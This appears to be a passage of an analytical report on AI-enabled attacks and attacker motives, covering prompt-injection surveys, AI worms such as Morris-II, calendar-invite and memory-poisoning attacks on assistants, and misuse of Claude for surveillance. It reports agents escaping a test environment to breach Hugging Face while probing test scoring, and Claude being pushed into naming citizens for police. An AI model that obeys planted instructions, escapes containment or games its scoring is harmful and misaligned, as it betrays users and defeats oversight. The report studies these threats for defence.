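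Google said it had never before seen attackers automate both finding a flaw and exploiting it. According to Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks*, Google's report distinguished this from an attack in which every stage is automatic. The headline of Otto (2026), *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, goes further than Google's claim. Several cases, including GTG-1002 and the JadePuffer ransomware operation, have been described as firsts of this kind, but for different degrees of automation.

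Google's analysts also write that current tools of this type "trade stealth for velocity", because they leave recognisable traces. Help Net Security reports that suspected Chinese espionage groups are experimenting with them too, although that trade-off should appeal more to thieves than to spies. The FBI warned in November that attackers had used one such tool, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare and other sectors. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) quotes the FBI as saying that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" attack many targets at once.

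In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that a criminal had planned to break into many systems through a previously unknown flaw, using an attack that Google believes was developed with AI. Google thinks its discovery may have prevented the attack. The case supports the claim that criminals want to carry out such attacks, but it provides little evidence of how much damage this one would have done.

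### Stolen AI access and hijacked assistants

Some attackers want access to AI systems through other people's accounts. In 2026, Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled several break-ins in which attackers ran up AI bills on victims' cloud accounts. Help Net Security reports that the fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day and reached $1 million in the worst cases. The attackers resell this access through underground shops. According to Anthropic, someone who steals an AI key can sell it, run attacks at the victim's expense, and make the activity look like the victim's.

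GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, sold what it claimed was discounted access to Claude but connected customers to a different model. The group also used its software to steal customers' own Anthropic login details, which it sold to other resellers.

Unlike the EchoLeak case, the GTG-50020 case involved an attacker with a hostile goal. This Russian-speaking criminal had previously broken into hotel booking and financial platforms, in one case stealing about 26 gigabytes of data and seeking between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The criminal then used prompt injection to get keys from an AI company's automated testing system, and used them to continue the attack. A follow-on campaign targeted about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt failed. Anthropic doesn't explain what the attacker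 would have done with the model. It stresses that the stolen keys came from customers and that nobody broke into its own systems, a claim it has an obvious interest in making.

An attacker can also seize an AI assistant to stay inside a company. Coin Insider relays a case from Google's November report in which a suspected North Korean group used fake recruiters to trick staff at cryptocurrency firms in North America and Europe. Once inside, the group changed the settings of Claude Code in the victims' code repositories. When a developer next started the assistant, it could download a program that gave the attackers remote access. Clearing the assistant's memory would not undo the changed settings. The group probably wanted to steal cryptocurrency, given its choice of victims.

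Symantec, a security company, used a decoy to observe an operation called "Skynet", which hijacked exposed AI services to mine cryptocurrency and to find more services to hijack. Its goal was one of the most ordinary in computer crime, and attackers like this want AI services mainly for computing power that someone else pays for.

### Surveillance and exposing opponents

Several governments, or companies working for them, have used Claude to watch people, with the goal of political control. They count as attackers here even where local law allows the surveillance, because Anthropic's rules forbid it.

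The largest system was in Mali. According to Anthropic, one person, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to do most of the engineering for a platform that could monitor about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. It was built for the state intelligence service and designed to get around a legal requirement for court orders. Claude wrote software for the system but did not analyse the intercepted calls and messages. The platform runs on local models, so banning the account stopped the design work but left the platform in use.

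In Iran, two linked units with ties to paramilitary and domestic security agencies built tools for identifying social media users. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. It also analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. In China, an operator who could not speak Arabic used Claude to approach people in Syria who might inform on Uyghur military units, and Claude translated their replies during the conversations. Another Chinese user asked for a report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first but, after further prompting, produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for police "control".

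In the surveillance cases, AI mostly replaced staff, which is the clearest benefit to the attacker. Governments have long kept files on dissidents, but each file takes someone hours to compile. Anthropic describes one Chinese office using AI to produce thousands of investigations a month, work that had once required many teams of analysts. The effect on the people investigated is much harder to establish, because Anthropic can rarely see what a police force does with a report.

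In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause), GTG-50029, targeted 42 political parties, media organisations, think-tanks and related companies in Europe, and broke into at least 14 of them. The attacker used stolen keys to AI services to run the campaign for a month. They took data on party members and donors, combined it with tens of millions of rows from other leaks, and published a service that let anyone search by name for people connected with the targeted movement. The attacker wanted to expose the data, unlike a spy, who would have kept it secret, or an extortionist, who would have demanded payment to do so.

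### Influence operations

Anthropic describes nine influence operations and rates most of them on the Breakout Scale, which measures how widely content spreads. The scale runs from one, for content that stays within a single community on a single platform, to six.

| Main audience or subject | Who ran it, according to Anthropic | What they produced | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic | A Russian speaker working with Russian state media | Daily radio content and forged government documents | 4 |
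| Six continents | A French advertising agency | About 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles | 2 |
| Malaysia | A technology company in Istanbul | About 1,000 fake accounts and profiles of voters | 2 |
| Moldova, Latin America, Africa and others | Four people supplying Russian state media | Articles and broadcast scripts | None given |
| Iran and abroad | People working for Iranian state propaganda bodies | Campaign plans and posts in several languages | 3 |
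| Bangladesh | One supporter of a party that had lost power | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | 3 |
| Iranians at home and abroad | People linked to an exiled opposition group | Conversations in the name of a real activist | 2 |
| Kenya | One unidentified person | Political posts in batches of 50 | 1 |
| Sudan and the Muslim Brotherhood | A person linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake influencer accounts and ghost-written UN testimony | 3 |

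The operations that reached the most real people used AI to help fill airtime on radio and television stations that already had an audience. Most of the other content drew little or no genuine engagement. The ratings can mislead because they measure spread across platforms more than persuasion. The Bangladeshi operation was rated three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although Anthropic found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. None of the nine cases includes evidence that an operation changed opinions or votes.

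The person running an influence operation may have different goals from the person who wants the influence. The French agency's articles supported different sides in different countries, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the agency was working for paying clients. The agency wanted fees, and its clients, whom Anthropic could not identify, presumably wanted the political effect. In the Central African case, someone also wanted security forces to act against real people, so the operator asked Claude to name them as militants. Claude refused, and the operator wrote the story with anonymous sources instead.

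### Weapons and biological research

Anthropic also reports six cases connected with conventional weapons. The most advanced involved a group in northern Yemen that was working on a guided rocket and on a ballistic missile intended to fly more than 2,000 kilometres. The group used several copies of Claude, one to write software, another to do research and a third to check the code. They test-fired a guided rocket, but the test apparently failed, since within hours they were asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they produced a usable weapon, but they had already built a simulation system that works without Claude.

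A small team of freelancers in Russia designed software for a swarm of attack drones that could select targets, including people, and order a detonation without human approval. They tested it in simulation and loaded some of the code onto circuit boards. A military researcher in China built a program for planning attacks on air defences and, partway through the work, changed its standard scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan. The other three cases involved a proposal for an anti-torpedo system, the purchase of restricted goods for Russian customers, and research on foreign microwave weapons.

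The aims of these projects are easier to establish than their results. Someone who fires a rocket and then asks why it failed is clearly trying to build a working one. How much Claude helped is less certain, because most of these people already had the relevant expertise and hardware, and Anthropic could see only part of each programme.

The biological cases are much weaker evidence about goals. Anthropic describes five in which scientists used Claude for research that could contribute to weapons but also to vaccines or treatments, including work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. In the bird flu case, safeguards on newer models limited the researcher to older ones, and Anthropic judged that the older models gave mainly clerical help. Anthropic says it does "not assert that they intended harm". The researchers or their suppliers hid their locations, and one platform sent questions that Claude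 would refuse to another company's model. But Anthropic doesn't offer its services in the countries concerned, which is enough reason for a scientist to hide. Worst-case arguments about engineered pandemics depend on someone wanting to cause one, and these cases don't show that anyone did.

### How investigators find cases, and what they miss

Many of these attackers became known because they were careless. Google found exploit_agent on an exposed server, Fagerland found the Cairn hackers the same way, and one of the ShinyHunters affiliates left a staging server visible. More careful attackers are presumably under-represented among the documented cases. Developers also see little of what happens on models they don't run. The Chinese air-defence researcher, for example, used a privately hosted model alongside Claude, and Anthropic could ban only the Claude account.

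Publishing cases can benefit a developer by showing that the company is vigilant, and an attack that only a powerful model could carry out also advertises the model. A victim can confirm a theft, and other security companies can look for the same traces, but only the developer has the full record of what the AI did. Claims about the AI's share of the work therefore deserve more caution than claims about what the attacker stole. Anthropic's 2026 report does include failures that a purely promotional document would leave out, such as a Chinese security bureau that used Claude across many sessions without being stopped.

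Anthropic's broader conclusions also go further than some of its cases support. It writes in one heading that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers", but also reports that no operation depended on an entirely new technique and that people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. The company estimates how much AI helped attackers by judging its effect on an attack's speed, scale and depth, but it has no comparable group who tried the same thing without AI.

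Independent confirmation is fairly rare. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of cyberattacks in which attackers used or probably used AI, had 289 entries in mid-November. Only 57 of them had two or more independent publishers. A case with a single publisher may still be true, but its details have had less scrutiny.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, experimental AI agents at OpenAI escaped from their testing environment and used exposed credentials and software flaws to enter parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human attacker was involved. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that OpenAI has since strengthened its security, and that California sued the company over the incident in November. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning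 and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

No criminal, spy or government wanted this to happen, so a threat model that starts from human motives would have missed it. The threat of punishment would not have deterred the agents, although it might make a developer more careful. But the agents exploited familiar weaknesses. They got in through exposed credentials, as the ShinyHunters affiliates did, and removing such credentials protects a company whether or not a person is behind the attack.

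## How common each goal is: measurements of attacks in the wild

To estimate how often attackers pursue each goal, researchers need to search material that, unlike the cases in Anthropic's report, wasn't selected for being notable. They have done this for prompt injections on public web pages, but for hacking and propaganda they have had to rely on narrower evidence, such as the accounts that a developer caught or chatbots' answers to test questions.

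### Prompt injections on public web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). Nearly all came from about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They added 3,346 results from Censys and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected machines, because these can find pages that no other page links to.

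They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as variations on telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions. This produced 31,206 matches, many of them harmless, since tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. Two reviewers grouped the matches by wording and position, inspected examples, and checked the unclear ones individually. They kept a match only if the text worked as an instruction to an AI system, rather than just quoting or explaining one. That left 15,387 confirmed injections. About half of these were in page *headers*, technical information that a server sends with a page and a browser doesn't display. The reviewers accepted every match in a header without further checks because they saw no ordinary reason for such phrases to be there.

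| Objective | Injections | Hosts | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems | 8,894 | 1,864 | Produce random numbers or endless nonsense |
| Protecting content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this page |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 | Include a telltale phrase in the reply |
| Overriding instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Ignore earlier instructions and do something else |
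| Manipulating reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Recommend this product, or cite this page |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system's hidden instructions or access keys |

The rows add up to 20,249 because one injection can have several objectives. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption, the largest row, as offensive and the next two rows as defensive, but many of the disruptors are probably website owners who want AI companies to stop copying their pages. At least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts must carry both disruptive and protective instructions, since the two host counts together far exceed the total. One notice tells AI systems to return random numbers, then claims that any company training on the site gives up its intellectual property. Whoever wrote it is plainly annoyed with AI companies, but bears little resemblance to the saboteur in a worst-case scenario. Only 157 injections, on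 24 hosts, tried to make an AI system run harmful commands, such as deleting a database.

The people manipulating reputations are closer to the attackers in earlier sections because they want money or influence. Most promoted a product or other content, and 48 injections promoted job candidates to automated screening systems. The number of injections can again be misleading, because a single website supplied 541 of the 1,521 by repeating on many pages the demand that AI systems treat it as the authoritative source.

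Few attacks tried to steal data. In nine of the 13 cases, the author asked for the AI system's hidden instructions, and in four, for secrets such as access keys. One author's request for a copy of the system's data may not have been serious, since they also asked for a limerick about cheese.

Injections of any kind were rare in Common Crawl, the only source Khodayari and colleagues used to estimate prevalence. They found injections on 285 hosts, or about one in 87,000, and describe their results as a lower bound. They searched for English phrases from known attacks, so they would have missed other languages, disguised wording and instructions inside images. Common Crawl also lacks most pages that require a login, and a careful attacker could show the planted text only to AI visitors and serve Common Crawl a clean page.

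To test whether these injections work, the researchers took 100 different ones and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials (1.6%). Small models followed it in 4.2% of their trials, and commercial models with private weights followed it in 0.6%.

Compliance was highest, at 3.9%, when the researchers had stripped the page down to plain text, and fell to 1.1% when the models received the page's code. Small models reached 8% with plain text. The code shows that a passage was invisible to human readers, which gives the model a reason to distrust it, whereas in plain text the passage looks like any other. But some of the apparent resistance with page code came from errors, which ended about a fifth of those trials, mostly because the page was too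 long for the model. In six trials, a model warned about the planted instruction and followed it anyway.

These trials tested whether a model's summary followed the instructions, most of which would have caused only a nuisance. An agent with permission to send email or make payments could do more harm by following a single instruction, but it might also have safeguards that the trials left out.

### Google's and Unit 42's counts

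For *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl for prompt injections. It matched phrases, used Gemini to classify the intent of each passage, and had people check the results. Most of the injections were pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI systems away. One page lured AI systems to a second page that never finished loading. Google classified attempts to steal data or delete files as malicious, and found that this category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

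Google published the percentage without the numbers behind it, so the increase could be a few dozen cases or many thousands. The malicious injections were also crude. Google's researchers didn't find significant numbers of attacks using the methods that security researchers had published in 2025, and thought that many of the people who wrote the injections were running experiments or playing pranks. Google still expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because AI systems can now do more for an attacker and automation makes attacks cheaper. Google and Khodayari and colleagues both found that serious attacks are rare, but they searched the same archive in similar ways and would have missed the same things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent searches.

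Monitoring data from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, are more alarming. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (2026) sorts injections by what the attacker wanted. The most common intents were irrelevant output (28.6%), data destruction (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). Unit 42 rates data destruction as "critical", its highest level of severity, so someone could accurately report that at least 14% of these attacks were critical.

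Unit 42 bases severity on the harm an injection would do if it worked, and has little information about which ones do. A hidden comment telling an AI system to delete its database counts as critical even if no system with a database ever reads the page. Google found similar instructions and judged them unlikely to succeed. The share of injections with such destructive goals is also uncertain. Attempts to run harmful commands made up about 1% of injections in Khodayari and colleagues' data, and the difference from Unit 42's figure probably comes more from how each team collected its material than from any change in attackers' goals.

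Unit 42's individual cases are more useful than its percentages, because some of them involve money. A page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve it as a legitimate advertisement, though Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this trick worked on a system in real use. Another page told AI agents to send $5,000 to the attacker's account on an online payment service. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint, another security company, found a page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment. Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tools, but neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Khodayari and colleagues drew up their categories from what they found, and their table has no separate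 row for fraud. So criminals have started trying to steal money this way, but on the open web they are a small minority among pranksters and annoyed website owners.

### The 832 banned accounts

Web scans cover one way of compromising an AI system and don't measure misuse. The largest published sample of misuse comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), by Guru, Moix and Klein of Anthropic. They analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared each account's activity with ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques, and recorded 13,873 uses of the techniques it lists.

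Of the 832 account holders, 560 used Claude to develop malicious software, and 54.9% used it to work on ways to disable a victim's defences. Only 54 used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Most therefore wanted help with preparation more than with the break-in. Use shifted modestly during the year, as attempts to list the accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9% and tool development fell by 12%.

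The catalogue describes methods, so it is hard to infer end goals from these figures. For example, the 55.9% of account holders who used Claude for techniques that collect files from a victim's machine could have been spies, extortionists or thieves. ATT&CK's "impact" category, which includes destroying data and interrupting services, made up 2.8% of the recorded techniques. This is only weak evidence that few of these account holders wanted sabotage, because someone who gets help writing a destructive program may not need help running it.

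Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, how much the model contributed, and the harm that occurred or could have occurred. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Because the researchers added the three components instead of multiplying them, an account can score well above zero even if its owner had no clear intent or never attacked anyone. They did this to identify which accounts deserve attention, and they say the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

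The rise is hard to interpret because the researchers studied only 832 of the accounts Anthropic banned, choosing those with enough detail to classify. They also acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They write that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but a change in the proportions of a selected group can't establish that. The figures do show that Anthropic caught more people using Claude for live operations than it had six months earlier.

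### The Pravda sites and chatbot answers

Propagandists can try to influence chatbots' answers by filling the web with text that the chatbots will find. The best-studied example is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. They also reported an audit by their employer, NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation. In the audit, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

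The audit used 15 false claims, according to Shumlianskyi (2025) in *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda*. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots accepted the false claim in 33.5% of answers and identified it as disinformation in 48.2%, while 18.2% were inconclusive.

Seven months later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported a much lower figure. On 22 April 2025, the researchers gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times each in Britain and four times in Switzerland, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%), almost all from Copilot, cited a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used the site to support the claim. Most of the others warned readers that the claim was unverified or linked it to disinformation, but about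 ten presented it as one side of conflicting reports.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to *data voids*, topics with so little reliable information that a chatbot uses whatever it can find. Three of their prompts concerned well-known claims that reputable media had debunked, and the other ten concerned obscure claims, half of them borrowed from NewsGuard. The citations came in response to the obscure prompts, which fits this explanation. An ordinary user would have to ask a very specific question about a neglected topic to get these citations, and even then the chatbot would usually be sceptical.

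They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its method of classifying answers, for using obscure prompts, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as false together with answers that repeated it. The unpublished prompts and method are a serious problem because nobody else can repeat the audit without them. The complaint about counting is hard to reconcile with The Decoder's breakdown, which lists flagged answers separately. The two teams also tested different small sets of chatbots, so the gap between 33% and 5% has no single clear cause.

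The disagreement partly mixes two questions, what the network's operators want and what they achieve. There is some direct evidence of intent. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Such a plan is most likely to work in a data void, so a data void isn't evidence against it. Alyukov and colleagues reason that a successful campaign would make Pravda sites appear in answers to all sorts of prompts, but a campaign that succeeds only where it has no competition would produce the same pattern they found. They accept that someone can create a data void artificially. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting such gaps, and a commentary in Ridl argues that the two studies don't contradict each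 other.

Alyukov and colleagues have the better evidence about the effect, since they describe how they chose their prompts and how often each kind led to a Pravda site. They also point out that Russian propaganda campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, which is a good reason to discount Dougan's boast. Neither study tested whether the answers changed anyone's mind, and developers have replaced many of the models involved. The Pravda case is evidence that people want to influence chatbots on a large scale, but little evidence that they can already shift public opinion this way.

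### Why there are fewer attacks than opportunities

The serious attacks that researchers have demonstrated far outnumber those in these counts. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) examines the same puzzle in internet security, asking why most users come to no harm each year although many neglect basic precautions. It argues that an attack on a large number of people has to be profitable on average, and most possible attacks aren't. For example, knowing the name of someone's dog might occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield.

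Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, says an attack is profitable when E{G} − C > 0, where E{G} is the average gain from an attack and C is its cost. The average has to include failed attacks, and the cost has to include finding suitable victims and turning access into money, which Herley thinks is the harder part. For instance, banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief with stolen passwords needs accomplices to withdraw the money quickly, and each is useful only once or twice. By his account, a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners only about $2.7 million.

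The campaign in which AI agents broke into more than 100 online shops used about $5,000 of AI processing, or about $4 for each site tried and $50 for each break-in. It would cover that bill if the average break-in earned more than $50. But many of the sites may have held nothing worth stealing. If only one break-in in ten earned anything, that one would have to bring in more than $500 to cover all ten. The hacker's time and the cost of turning stolen data into money would raise the figure. There is no public record of what the hacker earned, so it isn't clear whether the campaign made a profit.

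The usual reply is that AI lowers the cost of attacks and so changes which ones pay. *Offense at Scale*, by the security company Irregular, argues that defenders have long relied on "attacker scarcity", the assumption that serious attacks need rare skills and a lot of time. Herley's own model shows how much a fall in cost could matter. Suppose, for illustration, that one shop in 10,000 would yield $2,000 and the rest nothing. An attacker who spends $400 per attempt needs one attempt in five to succeed. To choose targets that well, they would need a visible sign that is about 2,000 times more common among profitable shops than among shops in general, and such a sign probably doesn't exist. At $4 per attempt, one success in 500 is enough, and the sign has to be only about 20 times more common. The attacker can then be far less selective, and many shops that were safe because nobody could tell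 they were worth attacking would lose that protection.

*The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, by Allodi, Massacci and Williams, tested its theory on data from two million attack signatures. It found that attackers who operate at scale mostly use simple exploits and are slow to develop new ones, because each new exploit has a large initial cost. A system such as exploit_agent, which turns security updates into working attacks without a human, could reduce that cost and lead attackers to adopt new exploits sooner.

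The savings are smaller if most of the expense is elsewhere. If converting one shop's data into money costs the thief $300, then cutting the processing bill from $50 to $5 reduces the total from $350 to $305, or about 13%. Large campaigns are also easy to notice, and Herley expects them to attract better defences and rival attackers competing for the same victims. AI can also help attackers profit from a break-in, as it did for the extortionist who had Claude analyse victims' finances to set the ransom. How much the calculation changes will depend on whether AI makes profiting from a break-in as cheap as carrying one out.

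This arithmetic applies only to attackers who are trying to make money, and Herley restricts his argument to them. A government may spend far more on a drone maker's designs than any criminal could sell them for. It also has a short list of targets and already knows why each is valuable. A criminal has to look for targets, and *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* describes a few victims of very high and visible value among a great many of little value.

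Spies are also the hardest attackers for these measurements to detect. Someone who wants one engineer's correspondence would send that engineer an email, which Common Crawl doesn't collect, and could prepare it with a privately hosted model that no developer monitors. The 13 attempts at data theft on public web pages are therefore almost no evidence of how often intelligence services try to steal data in private.

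## Experiments on keeping and spreading control of an AI system

Experiments can test some of the abilities a spy would need to control an AI system for years. These include keeping control after a session ends, spreading it to new systems, sending new orders, and withstanding a developer's attempts to remove it.

### Spread between email assistants

A *worm* is malicious software that copies itself from one victim to the next. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) showed that text can spread the same way between AI assistants. They named their worm Morris-II, after an internet worm of 1988. In their scenario, the victim's assistant saves incoming email in a database and looks up related messages whenever it drafts a new one. If it looks up the attacker's email, the instructions in that email make the model copy the same instructions into the draft, along with private information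 from the victim's other messages. The recipient's assistant saves that draft as incoming email, and the process starts again.

The researchers built their own assistant to avoid releasing a worm into a real product. They gave it 2,000 emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron and placed the attacker's email in each employee's mailbox. In the study's January 2025 update, the assistant carried out 3,000 writing tasks. When it could consult 20 stored emails per task, about one in five of its replies and expanded drafts contained both the worm and private data. The rate was lower when the assistant wrote a new email from only a subject line, because it retrieved the attacker's message less often.

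An outbreak can happen even if only one in five emails infects its recipient. Suppose each infected employee sends ten AI-drafted emails to colleagues who use the same assistant before anyone notices. Each victim would then infect about two more, so the number of new victims would double every round. If people notice after three emails, each victim infects only 0.6 others on average, and the worm dies out. They have a good chance of noticing because the stolen details appear in the draft. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make the instructions invisible, but they say the stolen data would still show.

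The researchers also tested whether the worm survived repeated copying by passing it along random chains of 20 employees. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, it copied itself and extracted data more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh step. By the twentieth, the rate fell to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many emails the model had to read. In a comparison of models, the rate at the twentieth step was near 100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 64% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models date from 2024, and the test assumed that every assistant in the chain would retrieve the attacker's email, which was far from certain in the other experiments.

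Morris-II would be of little use to a spy because the planted text affects the content of an email but not its recipients, so the stolen information reaches the victim's correspondents and never the attacker. Cohen and colleagues write that the attacker's role ends once the worm is launched, and they list spam, phishing, propaganda and embarrassment as possible aims. The stolen data was also unreliable. Even when the model read only ten emails, about 26% of the addresses it listed didn't appear in any of them.

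The same researchers built a detector that compares the emails a model has read with the one it writes, since a worm has to appear in both. It caught every worm in the main test and raised a false alarm about once in 66 emails. They didn't test it against an attacker who knew about it and adapted. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the study shows that such a worm is feasible, but nobody observed one spreading through public email systems.

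Later researchers studied AI agents. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects how a worm would spread among 40,000 copies of an agent called OpenClaw. With one especially compliant model, the attack succeeded 84% of the time. If every agent contacts five others per round, an infected agent would initially infect 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 others, and the worm would near its maximum spread within seven or eight rounds. Even if owners cleaned half of the infected agents each round, 37% to 58% of all agents would remain infected, depending on the model.

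The success rates were measured in experiments, but the outbreak was calculated using a standard model of diseases that leave no immunity. It assumes that an agent can catch the worm again as soon as its owner has cleaned it, which would not hold if a software update blocked the worm. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) studies spread between different agent platforms, also in controlled research environments. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) tests a worm that uses a language model to work out how to break into each new machine. Here the AI is the attacker's tool rather than the target, and the worm attacks ordinary computers in an isolated virtual network.

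### Control through a calendar invitation

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants on the web and on phones, which were already in public use. They used only their own accounts. The attacker sends an invitation, email or shared document containing planted instructions, then waits for the victim to ask the assistant something ordinary, such as what meetings are coming up. The study covers 14 scenarios. In the demonstrations, the assistant read out abuse, deleted an appointment, turned on a boiler, opened a window and started a video call that let the attacker watch the user.

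An attacker might want a window opened for a burglary or video for spying, but had to choose the victim and the action before sending the calendar invitation. Changing the plan would have meant sending another. Most of the control was also brief, because the planted text affected only the current conversation. The text could take effect again if the assistant reread the calendar entry, which is why Schneier and colleagues count the attack as persistent. For the scenario involving the assistant's long-term memory, Nassi and colleagues cited someone else's demonstration and didn't repeat it.

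They rated 73% of the threats as high to critical. Their ratings combine the possible damage with a "likelihood" score, which measures how easy an attack is, based on the equipment, skill, knowledge and preparation it takes, how often the opportunity arises, and how much the victim has to do. An attack that nobody has any reason to carry out can still score as very likely, so the 73% doesn't measure how often such attacks occur.

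The researchers reported the flaws to Google on 22 February 2025. By late June, Google had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection of planted instructions, and the researchers lowered their ratings to between very low and medium. Four months is plenty of time for a one-time theft, but an attacker who wanted to keep spying would have needed a new way in by the summer. A flaw that only an attacker knows about could last much longer, because nobody would have reported it to Google.

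### Poisoned memories

Planted text gives an attacker a firmer hold if it gets into an assistant's long-term memory. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a test of such attacks, describes the process with two equations:

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

After session t, the assistant updates its memory M using the old memory and the record of the session, τ. It begins the next session by retrieving context c from that memory, guided by the new task x. An attacker who alters what one tool returns, such as the text of a web page, changes the record of that session. The altered text can then enter the memory and later the context, even if the attacker never touches the system again. The attack requires the assistant to both save and retrieve the text, so a defender can stop it at either step.

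*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested this on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. In every class of attack, malicious instructions that had entered an agent's memory sometimes influenced a later session. Hermes was more vulnerable to the subtler attacks because it saves information more freely and loads its saved memory at the start of each session. Those features also help it with long tasks, so restricting them makes the agent less useful.

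Commercial assistants have the same weakness. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), planted content caused ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to save false memories about their users, which the assistants could use after the original content was gone. A false memory can be harder to spot than an instruction because it contains no suspicious command. An assistant that wrongly remembers that its user prefers a certain supplier will simply recommend that supplier.

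Defences gave mixed results. *MemPoison* (2026) covered ten families of models and found that checks on what an agent saves were much less effective against attacks more complicated than directly corrupting the memory. Some of these attacks combined several pieces of text, and others stayed dormant until a particular context came up. Warnings in the assistant's own instructions worked inconsistently in *Hidden in Memory*. Detectors that examined the model's internal activity did better. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.93 and 0.99, or between 0.74 and 0.85 when transferred to a different model. These detectors require access to a model's internal workings, which usually only the developer has.

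These experiments measure how many sessions an attacker's control lasts, but sessions can be five minutes apart. A spy would have to keep control for months while the user corrects the assistant's memory, the company updates the product and somebody may be looking for intruders. None of these studies reports keeping control that long against defenders who were trying to end it.

### Remote direction in the 36 cases

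Schneier and colleagues examined 36 attacks, at least 21 of which covered four or more stages of the kill chain. Those attacks all date from 2024 or later, and make up seven of the 12 cases from 2024 and 15 of the 21 since then.

This is good evidence that researchers can now link more steps than they could in 2023, but weaker evidence about lasting control. One attack on the coding agent Devin, for example, reached four stages without any persistence. The cases were also chosen for their prominence, and most are demonstrations by people looking for flaws. Assistants can now do more, which gives researchers more to try and may explain part of the increase.

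Only two cases included remote direction through the AI system itself, and the worm and the calendar study are not among them. In October 2024, a demonstration planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it repeatedly check a public website for new commands. In January 2026, another made Microsoft Copilot keep fetching instructions from the attacker's server, but its control lasted only one session. The table of cases records no spread to other systems in either demonstration. ZombieAgent, another attack on ChatGPT from January 2026, combined long-term memory with copying itself onward, but it had no remote direction.

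To command a growing network of hijacked assistants for years, an attacker would need all these parts to work in the same product and keep working as its developer fixed flaws. Taking over the victim's machine directly may be easier. In two of the 36 cases, researchers used planted instructions to run a program on the victim's machine, then controlled the machine with conventional hacking software. An attacker who can do that no longer needs the assistant, and defenders would have to look for an ordinary intruder.

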